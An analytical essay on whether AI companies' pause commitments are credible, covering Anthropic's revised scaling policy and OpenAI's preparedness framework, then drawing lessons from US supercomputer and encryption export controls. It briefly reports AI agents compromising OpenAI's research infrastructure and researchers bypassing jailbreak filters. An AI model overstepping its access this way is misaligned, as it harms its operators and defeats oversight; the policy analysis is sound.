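In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer adequately show that its models posed little risk of helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include filters that block dangerous requests even when users try to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its restrictions.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with this result. By then he worked at Anthropic, where he advised on carrying out the policy. Researchers gave the filters priority largely because the policy required strong resistance to jailbreaks. People in many departments, who had other work to do, also had to build the filters into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partners selling Anthropic's models used the filters too.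 Karnofsky doubts that all this would have happened without a public goal, though he isn't sure the goal deserved so much effort.

One researcher wrote in the comments on Karnofsky's post that his team had gotten past the biological filters with roughly 40 hours of work, and that a patch followed. But Anthropic kept its promise, and could do so while continuing to train and sell models.

Anthropic was less strict about the security half of the promise. In the same month, it stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, which Karnofsky thinks would have been unrealistic to achieve in the time available. The company therefore narrowed the most demanding requirement even at a threshold it had no wish to reach.

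### The promise Anthropic dropped

The next thresholds, for more advanced weapons work and for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, had conditions that were much harder to meet. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time unless Anthropic paused, potentially for years, or restricted its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

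In February 2026, Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause from its policy. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new policy. He argues that the old policy was a badly designed first version, and that neither a sudden rise in risk nor a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted the rewrite.

His most revealing argument is that the promise put Anthropic's risk assessments under "distortive pressures". Staff knew that if they declared a model over one of the harder thresholds, the policy would require Anthropic to slow down or pause alone. That could be extremely damaging to the company, and he thought the public would gain little from it. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want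 its staff to keep working under that pressure.

Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't persuade others that it is high. More than nine months after activating its weapons protections, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects the same to happen with later thresholds. He argues that a company that paused in the grey zone would look alarmist and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

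He rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gladly slow down if the others did. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, and has written a private document about them. But those circumstances depend on politics and on what evidence would persuade people, and he doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

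Anthropic has replaced the promise with Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky compares setting achievable goals to a runner getting a better time by aiming for a personal best than by aiming for a world record. If the company misses a goal, it will be embarrassed, its leaders will be annoyed, and performance reviews will reflect the failure. He concedes that these consequences are a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training.

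Karnofsky says Anthropic didn't wait to drop the promise until it was about to take effect because the distortions were already doing harm every day, and because dropping it at the last moment would have sent rivals a worse message. Fairly soon afterwards, in November, Anthropic announced that it had met its revised threshold for automated research. The definition had changed, so the comparison isn't exact, but under the old policy the company might well have had to choose between pausing and using its escape clause in the same month that it sold shares to the public.

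### Was it a broken promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had answered that the conditions were very clear. Habryka compares this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

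Habryka believes people made serious decisions based on these assurances. Some argued that America had to build powerful AI before China did, and trusted Anthropic's commitment to protect its models from Chinese theft. He had long told them this was impossible. He therefore thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the requirement but should never have let people rely on it.

Another commenter objected to Anthropic's remedy of removing the threat of a pause. The commenter argued that if such a threat tempts a company to understate its risks, that casts doubt on the company's ability to govern itself. The commenter also thought the grey zone was a poor reason to give developers more freedom, since they have more reason for caution if nobody can tell how dangerous the models are. A third commenter complained that the discussion had ignored money, even though Karnofsky stood to gain through his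 marriage from Anthropic's stock market listing.

Karnofsky replied that he had never presented a pause by one company as the purpose of these policies. METR's original proposal and his 2024 paper both contained escape clauses. He had seen many complaints about broken promises but few details of who promised what, or who made plans based on those promises. He also argued that stricter commitments aren't necessarily safer, because they can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong protections. He said the pressure he had described was psychological and didn't come from executives. Hubinger defended his earlier comment, saying it described where the policy's lines were and didn't claim they would never move.

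The escape clause only partly supports Karnofsky. Williams and Freund trace its history. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version applied if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under both versions, Anthropic started with strong protections and could lower them for a stated reason. Since February it has started with weaker protections, which it strengthens if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

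Anthropic's written policy always allowed revision, so the company didn't violate its text. But staff presented the policy as firmer than it was, and Karnofsky himself says Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. People who relied on that impression can fairly call this a broken promise.

Karnofsky thinks this wasn't time inconsistency, because a promise to stop regardless of rivals was never worth making. That may be true for the world, but the promise was useful to Anthropic between 2023 and 2026, when employees could use it to answer people who doubted the company, and keeping it would have hurt the company only later. Those incentives fit Kydland and Prescott's time-inconsistency problem well, even if the people involved changed their minds for honest reasons.

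His claim about distortion has since had a partial test. He predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once the consequences were milder, and the November announcement supports that prediction. But the public version of the August Risk Report was more reassuring than the private one, even though crossing the line would no longer have required a pause, so other pressures evidently remained.

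### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company will delay development if necessary in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the threshold for automated research, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to catch up. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model at that threshold can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

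The first promise is credible because a company well ahead of its rivals can stop for a while and still be in front. But both promises depend on strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models or safeguards, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Without that evidence, neither promise requires a delay. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision open.

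### OpenAI's clause and its pause

Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

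These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match rivals, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also suits weapons and cyberattack better than automated research. Outsiders can see when a rival releases a dangerous model, but a rival that had automated its research would gain most by using the model privately, which on a literal reading wouldn't trigger the clause. The competitive pressure would be greatest in a case the clause doesn't cover, so OpenAI would have to either keep its promise to halt at the Critical level or rewrite that promise.

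OpenAI stopped some work in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used in training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI said the stronger security had caused great cost and delays.

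OpenAI also introduced what amounts to a small-scale if-then commitment. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI has a good chance of keeping this promise, because each pause is a minor disruption and nobody has to decide the company's future when an alert arrives.

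On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and confined it to more secure systems. According to data OpenAI later published, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

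The 17.2% rise in the other models' computing power offset 85% of the 59.2% fall in Astra's, so the other models must have started with nearly three times as much as Astra. Astra's share of the total therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. The data cover a single week and one kind of training, and they start from a period when much of Astra's allocation was already going to tests of new safety measures.

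OpenAI's researchers had found other uses for the chips. This makes a promise to restrict one model more credible, because the company loses less by keeping it, but the restriction may also do little to slow the company down. That may be acceptable for a cyberattack threshold, because the restricted model is the dangerous one. A halt because of automated research would have to cover every model that could continue the research, and the company could no longer make up most of the loss by moving its chips to other uses.

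On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating before the model was released. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on preliminary evidence and for publishing figures that make its restrictions look less costly. But its systems had just been broken into, the public was watching, and the main pause lasted two weeks. In the inequality, *P* was unusually high and *C* fairly low, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a long halt over automated research.

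OpenAI has also begun to rewrite the Preparedness Framework as its models approach the thresholds. The Financial Times reported that the company had in July disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Rewriting the rules needn't weaken them. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, which the old thresholds do only once a model reaches them. But OpenAI described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star", so it hasn't yet promised to stop whenever it lacks one.

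### Calls to slow down from companies that kept going

Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned about the dangers of recursive self-improvement and made the case for a slowdown. At Anthropic, Marina Favaro, Jack Clark and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, have also called for slowing down. Both companies nevertheless continued their work. In the same week as Pachocki's warning, OpenAI wrote that rapid self-improvement wasn't necessarily an outcome it should pursue, but also reported strong progress towards its automated AI researcher.

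If pausing alone would merely hand the lead to a competitor, a company can sincerely and consistently call for a general slowdown while continuing to compete. Karnofsky argues that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, because nobody can dismiss the proposal as a loser's complaint.

But the companies give up very little by making these calls, and a company that had no intention of stopping could make them too. A company would be more convincing if it supported a law that restricted its own work, or offered to let rivals and inspectors check what it was doing. Williams and Freund made a similar point about Anthropic in the spring, writing that if the company believes only regulation can solve the problem, then by its own logic it must push harder for regulation than it has.

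According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. It has published how its models' text-prediction scores have changed over time, as a possible common measure of progress. It hasn't settled where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

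### What could make the promise credible

A larger penalty for breaking the promise, such as forfeiting a deposit, might on its own make matters worse. The more a company would lose by openly breaking its promise, the more it would gain by denying that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's old policy had this effect on its staff, if Karnofsky's account is right.

Somebody outside the company therefore has to judge whether it has reached the point where it promised to stop. Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers would suit this role. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, have reasons to be candid, and be approved by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees also see each Risk Report without redactions, which makes it harder to hide falsehoods in the public version. But the reviewers only publish opinions and cannot make the company stop. Karnofsky adds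 that qualified reviewers are scarce. Many suitable organisations are nonprofits that might want donations from Anthropic's employees.

Stopping costs a company less if its promise applies only when its rivals stop too. In the invented example, a six-month stop at five times the ordinary pace cost $30 billion. If $24 billion of that came from losing ground to competitors, a stop that applied to everyone would cost $6 billion, and the original $10 billion penalty would be enough. This works only if each company knows whether the others have stopped. OpenAI's data show that a company can easily move its chips from one model to another, so inspectors would need to see total computing use as well as the status of the model in question. One capable company that refused to join could also undo the agreement.

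A law can change both sides of the inequality, by adding fines and by making rivals stop too. Existing rules don't go that far. When OpenAI presented its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said that some of its internal practices already go beyond current legal requirements. In February Karnofsky saw no regulation close to requiring a pause under any circumstances. He had found policymakers much more willing to require what companies already do than something new. A company that drops a promise may therefore make a law on the subject less likely, although he thinks dropping it could equally persuade legislators that they "can't leave this up to the companies".

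Legislators could require companies to keep the promises they publish. That would strengthen existing promises, but it would also give every company a reason to publish weaker ones. A law meant to make companies stop would have to set the capability threshold itself and specify who decides when a model has crossed it.

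## How were export limits set for supercomputers while the market kept overtaking them?

The United States once set a threshold of this kind in its export rules for fast computers. An export control requires a seller to get permission, usually a licence, before sending a listed product abroad. People used fast computers to forecast the weather and analyse sales data, but also to design weapons and break codes, so exporters needed a licence to sell machines above a certain speed to some countries. As ordinary computers improved, the government kept raising the limit, from 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1991 to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, an almost thousandfold increase.

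Officials could calculate a machine's MTOPS from its hardware specification alone, but they had much more trouble deciding where to set the limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how the market undermined the early limits. In 1985 the government gave up controlling the first personal computers, which manufacturers around the world were selling by the million. In 1993 an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton to lift the supercomputer limits because her company's workstations now exceeded them. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits obsolete and suggested indexing them.

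From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence, and countries such as Iran and Iraq could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table gives the general supercomputer limit for 1991 and 1994, and after that the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. The later figures come from *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), and from GAO reports with the same main title from 2000 and 2002.

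| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Commercial machines for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Some workstations exceeded the limit by 1993 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | About 4,200 for the fastest widely sold machines in 1995 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | About 4,800 for the fastest widely sold machines |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 8,983 for an Intel server with eight processors |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,251 for an eight-processor Intel server expected that July |
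| August 2000 | 28,000 | 26,000 for an eight-processor server expected in early 2001 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | About 70,000 for a cluster of ordinary computers in early 2000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | Nearly 190,000 for a server with 32 Intel processors, sold by one company |

Until the mid-1990s, the government raised the export limit only after ordinary machines had overtaken it. By 1999, it was setting limits to fit machines that manufacturers hadn't yet released.

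### A method with two bounds

Goodman and colleagues began with the premise that a control is useful only if some problems important to national security require a very fast computer, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and governments can control the computers. They used these three conditions to work out a lower and an upper bound for the limit.

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that the government can't control. A computer is hard to control if it is small and cheap, if dealers sell thousands of them, and if buyers can upgrade it themselves. Silicon Graphics sold one model for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. A customer could buy a small version below the limit and add processors later without the manufacturer knowing. The authors assumed that such a machine became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, because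 by then a second-hand market had developed. They also looked at computers built in Russia, China and India, but the uncontrollable Western machines were faster.

To find the upper bound, the authors looked at military work that couldn't be done on a computer whose export was uncontrollable, then looked for the slowest computer that could do the least demanding part of that work. They interviewed engineers and used data on about 700 Defense Department applications. Most of the data described the computers people had or wanted, which could be much faster than they needed.

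An export limit set below the lower bound burdens exporters without keeping the machines from anyone, while one set above the upper bound allows military uses that the government could still have hindered.

In 1995 the study put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS. The next important group of military uses, which included developing acoustic sensors, processing radar images and tracking missiles from ships, needed 7,000 to 8,000. The government could therefore justify a limit anywhere between 4,200 and 7,000. A limit near 7,000 would last longer and leave very few additional military uses uncontrolled.

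The study projected that the lower bound would reach 4,800 MTOPS in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. A limit of 7,000 would then no longer have been justified, because buyers everywhere could get faster machines. The government could have raised the limit towards 10,000 to protect another group of uses that required 10,000 to 15,000 MTOPS, including military weather forecasting and simulations of nuclear blasts. But the study also projected that uncontrollable machines would pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, after which a limit could not protect those uses either.

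Export limits could still restrict more demanding uses after ordinary machines became powerful enough for others. For example, processing the signals from a planned array of underwater sensors needed at least 120,000 MTOPS. But the limits protected less each time ordinary machines overtook another group of uses. By 1995, they could no longer deny anyone the computing power to design a basic nuclear weapon.

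The Stanford team repeated the exercise in Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". There were many military uses, but it was getting harder to find one that was extremely important, that an adversary was able to pursue, and that would be severely held back without a computer governments could control.

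### How far the 1996 limits followed the method

The 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers fits the study well. For military buyers in the same countries, the government set the limit at 2,000, far below the study's lower bound. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that officials couldn't explain how they chose that number. A low limit can still prompt officials to examine a sale more closely, but by the study's reasoning it couldn't keep a determined military from getting a 2,000-MTOPS computer.

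GAO also criticised the study itself. The study had called machines uncontrollable without estimating what controlling them would cost, and its figure for how many units were too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. It also hadn't assessed what China or Russia could do with the computers, on the grounds that the government didn't collect the necessary data. The executive branch raised the limits without assessing the threat itself.

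This weakness affects the whole method, because whether a computer is "uncontrollable" depends partly on how much effort people are willing to put into controlling it. An official who wants to promote exports will judge a computer uncontrollable sooner than one who worries mainly about weapons.

Control became harder after the 1996 change, which left exporters to judge for themselves whether a buyer had military connections. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations. Inspectors who visited a buyer could confirm that a computer was there, but usually not how it was being used. By early 2002, more than 700 checks in China were outstanding.

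### Available from whom?

Foreign availability is the degree to which buyers can get a controlled product from suppliers outside the controlling country. American export law counted a product as available abroad only if foreign suppliers offered it without restriction, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that the American control could no longer achieve its purpose.

GAO found in 1998 that, by that standard, computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to tier 3 countries. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and their main rivals were three Japanese companies. Japan, Germany and Britain had export controls similar to America's. India's own machines reached about 2,000 MTOPS and China's about 2,500, although China claimed 13,000 for its newest.

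The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. It preferred to consider worldwide availability from any source, including American manufacturers and their resellers. Yet earlier in 1998 it had told Congress that setting limits above foreign availability was "the key to effective export controls".

The two ideas describe different problems. If a Chinese laboratory can freely buy an equally good German computer, an American ban only moves the sale to Germany, but if the laboratory gets an American computer through a dealer in another country, better enforcement might prevent the sale. American policy can also create worldwide availability. Each higher limit lets more machines into the second-hand market, and officials can then cite those machines as a reason to raise the limit again.

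Commerce's case was reasonable for small computers sold in the hundreds of thousands, which nobody could realistically track, but weaker for large servers sold in small numbers.

### Limits set for the next server

A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase in the export limit to Congress. He had to report how available computers between the old and new limits were from other countries, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security.

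The 1999 report said the newly freed computers could help design advanced aircraft and detect submarines, but that the government was freeing them only because they were too widely available to control. The new limits were set just above the expected performance of two Intel servers due in mid-2000. The limit for civilian buyers was 12,300, compared with 12,251 for the eight-processor server, and the limit for military buyers was 6,500, compared with 6,250 for the four-processor server.

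GAO doubted that the eight-processor servers were uncontrollable. They had gone on sale only that summer, an industry forecast put sales in 2000 below 200,000, and customers had to go back to the manufacturer to add a processor. Under the Stanford study's two-year rule, a server released in mid-2000 would become uncontrollable in mid-2002. But the same study had forecast uncontrollable machines of more than 16,000 MTOPS by the end of the decade, so a limit of 12,300 was defensible even though the government explained it poorly.

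Later increases are harder to defend. When the limit rose to 28,000 in August 2000, the president's report covered 22 military uses, while the 1998 Stanford update had identified 172 that were run on computers up to that speed. Some of the 172 may already have been beyond the reach of controls, since a program run on a fast machine doesn't necessarily need one. After the January 2001 increase, Susan Westin of GAO told the Senate that the government had again failed to address all the military uses or assess the effect on security, according to LinuxSecurity's *GAO knocks computer export controls*.

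The increase to 190,000 began with an August 2001 letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Defense officials told GAO that industry had argued that servers with 32 Intel processors would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the important market in the long run, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed at 85,000. The government had argued in 1999 that the armed forces depended on a strong American computer industry, so lost exports would eventually weaken the military too.

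The president's report named ten companies that would make the servers, but by May 2002 only one did. Some of the others told GAO that they saw no market for such powerful machines. Commerce had not formally assessed foreign availability, because industry had made its case informally. Defense officials said the limit was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs.

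There was also little evidence for the fear of foreign competition. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. Most other countries in the international export control group kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS, which left American companies with an advantage. The existing American limit wasn't stopping many sales either. Commerce approved 15 of the 16 licence applications it received that year for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more. That suggests the control did little harm to industry, but it also makes it hard to argue that it did much for security.

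The strongest argument for higher limits was that buyers could link cheap computers into a cluster. GAO itself had called the controls ineffective in 2000 because clusters of ordinary parts could reach about 70,000 MTOPS, above the limit of 28,000. The State Department used the same argument to defend the 2002 increase. But specialists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 found them inferior to a single fast machine. Clusters suited problems that divide into nearly independent parts, but many military problems can't be divided that way.

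The 1996 limit for civilian buyers followed the two-bound method more closely than any other increase. The 1999 increase used a loose version of the lower bound, and the government did not try to find an upper one. Between August 2000 and 2002, the government went from matching the limit to eight-processor servers to matching it to 32-processor servers. The server it expected when setting the August 2000 limit performed at about 3,250 MTOPS per processor, and the 2002 server at about 5,900. Faster chips therefore account for less than a doubling of the limit, and the rest of the sevenfold rise came from using four times as many processors. The government chose to free a larger class of machine, and commercial interests explain that choice better than any loss of control over exports.

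### A new metric

Advisers and officials had long known that MTOPS was a poor measure. It barely reflected how quickly a computer moved data between its processors and memory, and by 1997 one computer could perform twice as well in practice as another with the same rating. The Commerce Department said in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law.

In 2006 the department adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, expressed in weighted teraflops (trillions of calculations per second). It gave the vector processors used in specialised supercomputers three times the weight of ordinary ones, which directed the control more towards machines that few companies made. The problem of clusters remained, because a limit on individual computers can't solve it, however good the measure.

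### From computers to AI models

The method applies fairly directly to an AI model that could help someone make a weapon. The lower bound would be the ability of the best model that anyone can already download, and the upper bound would be the least ability that would give an attacker serious help. Restricting access to models makes sense while there is a gap between the two bounds. As with computers, sellers can close that gap through their own releases.

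Companies now run AI agents in large teams, much as computers are linked into clusters, so a test of one agent may understate what an attacker could do with hundreds.

People disagreed about where to set the limit for computers, but they could agree on a machine's MTOPS before it left the factory. A model's abilities, by contrast, have to be tested, and the results depend on the tester's skill and on whether the model shows what it can do. Even after weeks with Anthropic's data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had accelerated.

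The computing power used to train a model is easier to calculate, but a limit based on it would soon be outdated. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, a model would match one trained two years earlier with nearly eight times as much computing power.

The method fits automated AI research least well, because export limits determine who may receive a machine, and a company can automate its own research without sending its model to anyone.

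Even where the method works, wide availability doesn't make an ability safe. The computers that the government released from export limits in 1999 were still useful for hunting submarines. GAO therefore recommended in 2000 that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures the country needed against adversaries with faster computers. Governments would need similar plans for a dangerous AI ability that is already widely available.

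## What happened when export controls covered products that civilian markets depended on?

In 1999 the United States moved to loosen export controls on one technology that civilian customers depended on and tightened them on another. It announced that companies could soon sell strong encryption almost anywhere, and it began to treat commercial communications satellites as munitions. The government justified both decisions on national security grounds. An international rule on hacking tools, agreed in 2013, later caused a different problem because its wording also covered the work of people who defend computers.

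### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, governments were almost the only buyers, and the United States put encryption on the Munitions List with weapons. Computers changed the market because two computers need encryption to communicate securely without human help, whereas people on the telephone can recognise each other's voices (Diffie and Landau, 2000, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*).

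Munitions rules were much stricter than the rules for dual-use goods. An exporter needed a licence that named the final customer, which was awkward for a company that sold through dealers. Officials could also refuse a licence even when the buyer could easily get the same product elsewhere. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) describes an American bank that wanted encryption for its own branch in China. The State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

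In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reached a compromise with the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security. Products using approved encryption methods could be cleared for export quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper may have to try. The committee looked for a technical reason for the 40-bit limit, found none, and thought it was most likely a political bargain.

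In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the 40-bit key to a test order sent through Netscape's web software. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. That machine could test more than 830,000 keys a second, enough to try every possible key in 15 days.

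Diffie and Landau point out that even weak 40-bit encryption, if widespread, would have been a serious obstacle for an intelligence agency, because interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. The 40-bit limit gave companies too little protection and could still have kept the NSA from collecting some information.

Key length was also a poor way to tell civilian encryption from military encryption, because a bank that moves a billion dollars needs encryption about as strong as a general does. Diffie and Landau contrast this with guns, which can be classified by calibre because hunters don't need artillery.

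American law never limited encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened it there too. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape offered a stronger browser in shops, with 128-bit keys available, but it kept the free internet version weak because foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the free version because it was easier to get.

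### Weighing commerce against intelligence

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. By March 1996 a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. But a government study found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any foreign manufacturer. The National Research Council's committee thought both findings mattered. Foreign products existed, but many were separate security programs that people found inconvenient, and some were badly made. One British program accepted a key of a single character. (The committee had no reason to think that American security programs were better on average.)

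Major powers made their own encryption, which American export rules couldn't prevent. The controls mainly kept encryption from people who would use it if it came with their word processor but wouldn't go looking for it. The NSA still benefited considerably from this. Prosecutors investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann after his free encryption program spread online. In discussing his case, the committee said that two copies abroad posed no plausible threat but 20 million might.

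The cost to business was even harder to establish. The committee could only estimate that the affected market was worth between a few hundred million dollars and many tens of billions a year. Officials said they approved nearly every licence application, but companies replied that they didn't apply when officials had told them informally that the answer would be no. Foreign customers who expected delays might never approach an American company, and nobody would record those lost sales.

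Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified details. The committee recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them. It wanted products with 56-bit keys to be easy to export, and it wanted the government to raise that level as technology improved. In return, manufacturers would have to give the government full technical specifications. The committee accepted that relaxing the controls might hinder intelligence in the short term, but it expected the NSA's ability to read foreign messages to decline whatever the rules were. It considered a strong American computer industry worth the risk.

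A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so the student's machine would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a special-purpose machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Like the supercomputer limits, the recommended level had soon become outdated, in this case after two years.

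President Clinton moved control over exports of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in November 1996. In the accompanying memorandum, the White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the importance of the market to the American economy. The change was smaller than it looked because State Department staff moved to Commerce to do the same work, and the Justice Department gained a role in the process. Commerce also didn't apply its usual exception for software already available from foreign sources to encryption.

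The administration still hoped to allow sales of encryption while keeping the ability to read encrypted messages. It applied looser export rules to products with "key recovery", which lets someone other than the user obtain the key. A similar idea had already failed. In 1993 the government proposed a standard with a built-in way for officials to read messages, but few people used it after the government adopted it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the administration retreated from key recovery in 1998, when it relaxed the rules for 56-bit products and for stronger ones sold to users such as insurance companies.

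### The courts and the liberalisation of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for his academic paper, his program and his English instructions for writing the program. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

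In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The judges held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, could count as speech. The export rules gave officials "boundless discretion" over who could publish it, and set no deadline once an application reached the president. An applicant who lost couldn't ask a court to review the decision. The rules also let people export code in a printed book while restricting the same code on a floppy disk.

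Bernstein's victory did not last, because the government won a rehearing, which cancelled the panel's opinion. The government then changed the rules before the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the court dismissed the appeal in April 2000, though Bernstein continued to challenge the new rules until 2003. That same April, another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but the controls it was considering had already changed.

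On 14 January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) began allowing companies to sell encryption of any key length to private customers everywhere except seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Most products still needed a technical review, but an exporter could ship 30 days after applying unless officials objected. Programmers could put open-source code online without a review if they told the government where it was. These changes removed much of what Bernstein had complained about, so the courts probably influenced the rules even though he never got a lasting judgment.

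Foreign competition also affected the details. In January the bureau promised to respond if the European Union freed encryption exports among friendly countries. In October it removed the 30-day wait and the separate treatment of government customers for exports to the EU and eight other countries.

### What officials expected to lose

Law enforcement and intelligence officials had opposed immediate decontrol. According to Salon (2002), FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress that easing the restrictions would be "devastating to law enforcement". In July 1999 the NSA's deputy director, McNamara (1999), warned in *Statement for the Record* that much of the information the agency gathered could quickly become unavailable. Many of the world's messages were still unencrypted, and she expected immediate decontrol to speed up the use of encryption by terrorists, drug traffickers and weapons dealers.

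McNamara also expected the NSA to lose information if Congress passed the SAFE Act, a bill that would have abolished the export reviews. When American companies applied to export a product, the agency learned how it worked, who was buying it and why. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, rejected the argument that strong encryption was already everywhere. In *Statement by The Honorable John J. Hamre*, he said that it was still difficult to use well on a large scale.

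Two months later Hamre helped announce the new policy. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), a reporter asked him what had changed. He answered that he had objected to losing the technical reviews and the reports on where products went, and that the new policy kept both. He denied that the White House had sacrificed security for industry, and said that the Defense Department had written the first draft. He added that the department needed strong encryption more than anyone because it was the country's largest user of computer networks.

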